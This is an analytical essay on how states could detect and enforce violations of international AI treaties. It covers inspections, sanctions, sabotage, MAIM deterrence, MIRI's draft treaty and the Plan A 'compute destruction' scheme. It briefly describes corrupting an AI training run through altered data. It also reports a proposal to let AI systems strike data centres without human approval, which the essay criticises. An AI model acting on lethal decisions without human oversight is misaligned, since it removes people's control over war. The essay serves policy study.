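The AI Futures Project proposes limiting the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* supports this idea despite objecting to the rest of the plan. The project also suggests making companies spend perhaps 80 per cent of their compute on serving customers, leaving 20 per cent for research. A strict limit on the gap could force a company to release a model like Mythos before defenders had repaired the flaws it could exploit. Regulators could avoid this by letting the company withhold the model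 but requiring it to show independent inspectors what the model can do.

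## What can other states do about a suspected violation?

A state that suspects a rival of running a secret AI programme can respond in many ways, from asking about it privately to bombing a data centre. The right choice depends on the probability that the suspicion is correct, which is often lower than it seems.

### How much a warning proves

Suppose 5 per cent of rivals cheat, and a warning system catches 80 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest states. In 1,000 assessments, the system would flag 40 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest states. Only 40 of the 135 warnings would be correct, so a flagged state would have about a 30 per cent chance of being a cheat.

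Whether a 30 per cent chance of cheating justifies action depends on the benefit of acting against a real cheat, *B*, and the harm of acting against an honest state, *H*. If *p* is the chance that the rival is cheating, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or when *p* is above *H*/(*H* + *B*). If sanctions have a benefit of 100 and a harm of 25, the threshold is 20 per cent, so one warning is enough to justify them. If sanctions would do less to stop a real cheat and *B* is only 50, the threshold is 33 per cent and one warning is not quite enough.

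An attack needs much better evidence than sanctions do, because it kills people and could start a war. If attacking a state that is cheating has a benefit of 100 and attacking one that is not has a harm of 400, the chance of cheating must be above 80 per cent for the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm. A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise that chance to 77 per cent, just below the threshold, and a third would raise it to 96 per cent. A government can also lift sanctions if it was wrong.

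But false alarms become more dangerous as leaders believe the stakes are higher. A government that expects a rival's success to be catastrophic may put the benefit of stopping it at 10,000 instead of 100. The threshold for an attack then falls below 4 per cent, so a single warning that is probably false seems to justify war.

### Private challenges, inspections and publicity

The easiest response is to raise the suspicion privately. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw the Soviet Union using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles in flight, which may have broken the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States raised the matter in a confidential commission the two governments had set up for such questions, and the activity soon stopped without the Soviet Union having to admit anything. Asking privately about a data centre's power use would let an innocent state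 explain itself, but it would also warn a guilty one to hide the evidence.

Demanding an inspection is a stronger response, but governments have been reluctant to do it. No state has ever used the challenge inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A state that demands one may have to reveal what its spies know, may face a demand in return, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The treaty's executive council can also block a request within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote. Even if an inspection went ahead, the host could keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they entered the country. That may be too little time to clean up a chemical plant, but an operator could erase a model and its training records much faster.

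In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, demanded a special inspection of two places in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal added to the evidence against it, though Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors shows that a state can also refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation.

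Inspections are easier to request when they are routine. In 1986 European states, the United States and Canada gave each other the right to inspect large military exercises at short notice. American officers first used this right near Minsk in August 1987, and such inspections soon became routine. An AI treaty could similarly let each member carry out a few inspections a year without accusing anyone.

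Publicity can make an inspection hard to refuse, but it may not stop the suspected activity. In September 2009 the American, French and British leaders revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it realised that others knew. Inspectors visited in October, but Iran kept the plant and was enriching uranium there by January 2012.

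### Sanctions, sabotage and attack

Sanctions later helped to limit Iran's nuclear programme. In 2012 American and European sanctions sharply reduced Iran's oil sales, and in 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the deal lasted barely two years. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

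Chip controls are the most obvious sanction against a secret AI programme. They can stop it from growing and make broken chips hard to replace, but they do not remove the chips it already has, and smugglers have evaded the American controls on China. They may also be too slow, since sanctions took years to bring Iran to an agreement and a violator in Gan's example needs 12 months at most.

Sabotage can work faster. The Stuxnet attack on Natanz changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the site. Iran replaced them and went on to produce more enriched uranium than before. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's enrichment programme range from a few months to about two years. The software also spread beyond Natanz, and security researchers began studying it in 2010.

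A saboteur could corrupt an AI training run in a similar way. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack that crashes the computers may set them back only a few hours. Small changes to the data or calculations could do more damage, because the developers might keep training the corrupted model for weeks before noticing. Once they found the cause, they could return to an earlier copy.

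Attack is the most severe response. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The strikes badly damaged all three. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The United States was fighting Iran again eight months after the June strikes.

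The attack set back Iran's plants but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Losing that knowledge would be worse with AI, because copies of a model stored elsewhere would survive the bombs.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" or MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres.

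In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that MAIM relies on preemption, like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects retaliation if it attacks. Under MAIM, rivals would act before the project succeeded, so a victim would not need to survive an attack or identify the attacker. This answers the objection that states could not trace sabotage reliably enough to retaliate.

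The threat can work only if rivals know when to carry it out. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states need red lines that they can monitor and communicate clearly. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose one at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. That would be hard to see from outside, because automated research can use the same chips and electricity as research led by people. Companies may also cross the line gradually, as people make fewer of the decisions.

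David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect it to take months to years, and that states could set earlier red lines. They also argue that red lines can be vague, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. The comparison is weak because bringing down the grid would obviously be an attack, whereas many AI companies already plan to automate their research and would not consider that an attack.

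Frontier AI projects are easy targets for now. Their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, their security is often lax, and rivals could cut off their supply of chips. But MAIM requires a difficult balance, with security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model yet weak enough for other governments to watch and sabotage the project. It also works better against large projects at known sites than against covert programmes, which worry treaty negotiators most, because rivals may not know where those programmes are.

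Even a threat of sabotage that would probably succeed might not deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues point out that a state that stops its project loses about as much as it would lose to sabotage. Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 5, and rivals would sabotage it successfully 90 per cent of the time. The state still gains by trying, because a 10 per cent chance of 100 is worth 10, which is more than the project costs. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it, unless rivals added further punishment.

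Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state under threat would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn that it was willing to take extreme risks. These effects would slow a race, but this would achieve less than preventing a bid for dominance.

Escalation is the most serious objection. Rehman and colleagues fear that bad intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that most past sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic step from current US-China relations. Iran is a poor guide here because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

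Hendrycks and Khoja propose an agreed ladder of responses that starts with limited sabotage, so that states can recognise what might come next. They think the danger comes from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM, and that governments will see sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that racing also risks war, but warns that MAIM works only if governments share the belief that going ahead is dangerous. It predicts that deterrence will be temporary as chips and algorithms improve. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a way to gain some years in which states could agree on verification, and the case for MAIM is much stronger if they do.

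### Two proposals for enforcement

MIRI's draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both rely on the United States and China to enforce limits, but they differ on how much computing power the world should build in the meantime.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and approval required above 10²² | Restricted algorithms, with more chips in audited data centres |
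| Who decides | A US–China Executive Council that can admit other states | Governments regulate their own companies and bargain over disputes |
| Early responses | Diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans | Diplomatic pressure, tariffs and further controls |
| Last resort | Disrupting the project by other means | Destroying the rival's new data centres |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does not specify what members could do as a last resort, beyond using "other means at their disposal". It also proposes putting pressure on states outside the treaty, starting with controls on chips and the machines that make them. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before someone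 else caught up.

The draft treaty lets existing chips keep running today's models under supervision. This keeps useful services available, but it also means a state that leaves the treaty can restart training quickly. The researchers acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force a violator to spend a decade rebuilding. They chose the milder rule because they thought governments were more likely to accept it.

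Plan A would let the number of chips grow, so it needs a way to undo that growth if the deal collapses. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes two methods. New chips could require regular codes from the rival country and stop working if the codes stopped. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China built its own in Canada. If war seemed likely, each country could seize or destroy its rival's machines without firing missiles at the rival's home territory. Kokotajlo would accept other host countries and expects some to volunteer in return for money and influence over AI.

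He wants this "mutually assured compute destruction" to be very damaging so that nobody uses it in a quarrel over tariffs. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the damage would also discourage states from using it when they should. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because its rival would retaliate. Under Plan A, a state that destroyed a cheat's data centres would expect to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation would protect the cheat. The losses might eventually include chip factories and robots, and therefore most of the physical economy.

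Forethought estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase made AI development five times faster, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Within that time, inspectors would have to detect a violation and leaders would have to agree to wreck their own economies. The exact speeds are speculative, but if more chips bring faster progress, as the plan itself assumes, the time to respond would shrink as computing power grows.

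Kokotajlo replies that a government expecting a rival to conquer it would accept even enormous losses to prevent it. If governments refused to do so because the danger seemed small, they would at least have had several extra years to study it. This is less reassuring if they are wrong about the danger, and he says regulators' mistakes are the project's greatest worry. He also considers it reasonable to ban new data centres and allow better algorithms, as Forethought prefers, but he objects that governments can destroy chips and cannot make people forget an algorithm.

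As another remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm much more dangerous. It would also contradict the principle that people should always be involved in military decisions, which Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on in November 2026.

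Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that exposed data centres invite an early attack. A state with hidden nuclear submarines can wait to find out whether a warning is real, but the owner of a data centre that a rival could seize within hours may feel pressure to use or protect it at once.

### Political objections

MIRI's draft gives control to the United States and China because no agreement could work without them, but if either were accused of a violation, it would help decide its own case. At the United Nations, a great power can block even an investigation of an ally. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, weeks after investigators had blamed the Syrian government for using sarin. A neutral technical body could publish findings, but it could not make either superpower accept a penalty.

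The accuser may also be unable to show its evidence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but it did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia denied the charge and asked for proof. NATO's members did not jointly declare Russia in breach until December 2018. A similar delay in proving an AI violation could last longer than the secret programme itself. Inspections help because they can produce evidence that everyone may see, even if the original tip stays secret.

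Governments do not always control their own agencies. In 1970 President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of America's biological toxins, but a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, and the agency's leaders discovered it only in 1975. Until then, a president could have honestly denied that the country had any. A copy of an AI model would be even easier to keep. Other states may have to decide whether to punish a government for something it did not know about. The best first step may be to challenge the government privately and give it time to investigate.

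Friedman adds that the American government does not own the country's AI laboratories and data centres. Congress would have to pass laws, courts would hear companies' objections, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but has much less experience of independent audits that limit the Communist Party. He thinks Plan A treats the United States as if it had China's control over companies, and China as if it had America's experience of independent audits.

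Unequal terms could prevent an agreement. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to published algorithms and time to catch up, so the American government might reject it. Chinese leaders could see a treaty that preserved the American lead as a way of keeping China behind. Better monitoring would not settle that dispute or stop leaders from later abandoning an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, provided for inspections, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

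### What imperfect enforcement can achieve

Supporters of these agreements need enforcement to keep hidden programmes small and slow while open work, or research on safety, moves ahead, but it does not have to catch every violation or close every programme. Even mild penalties can help, and governments can impose some of them based on a single warning. For example, if a secret programme started with 500,000 chips, lost a fifth of its remaining chips to failure each year, and could not replace them because of export controls, it would have about 256,000 after three years and 164,000 after five.

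The AI Futures Project's estimate that a covert effort would need more than a decade assumes that progress depends on compute. Some people think a small programme could move much faster. Kokotajlo argues that if a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading developers could do it in months with their far greater resources, so anyone who fears the hidden cluster should worry even more about having no agreement. This is a good argument for slowing the open race, but it does not make the hidden cluster harmless. If small programmes can move that fast, a treaty would gain much less time and would have to restrict research as well as chips.
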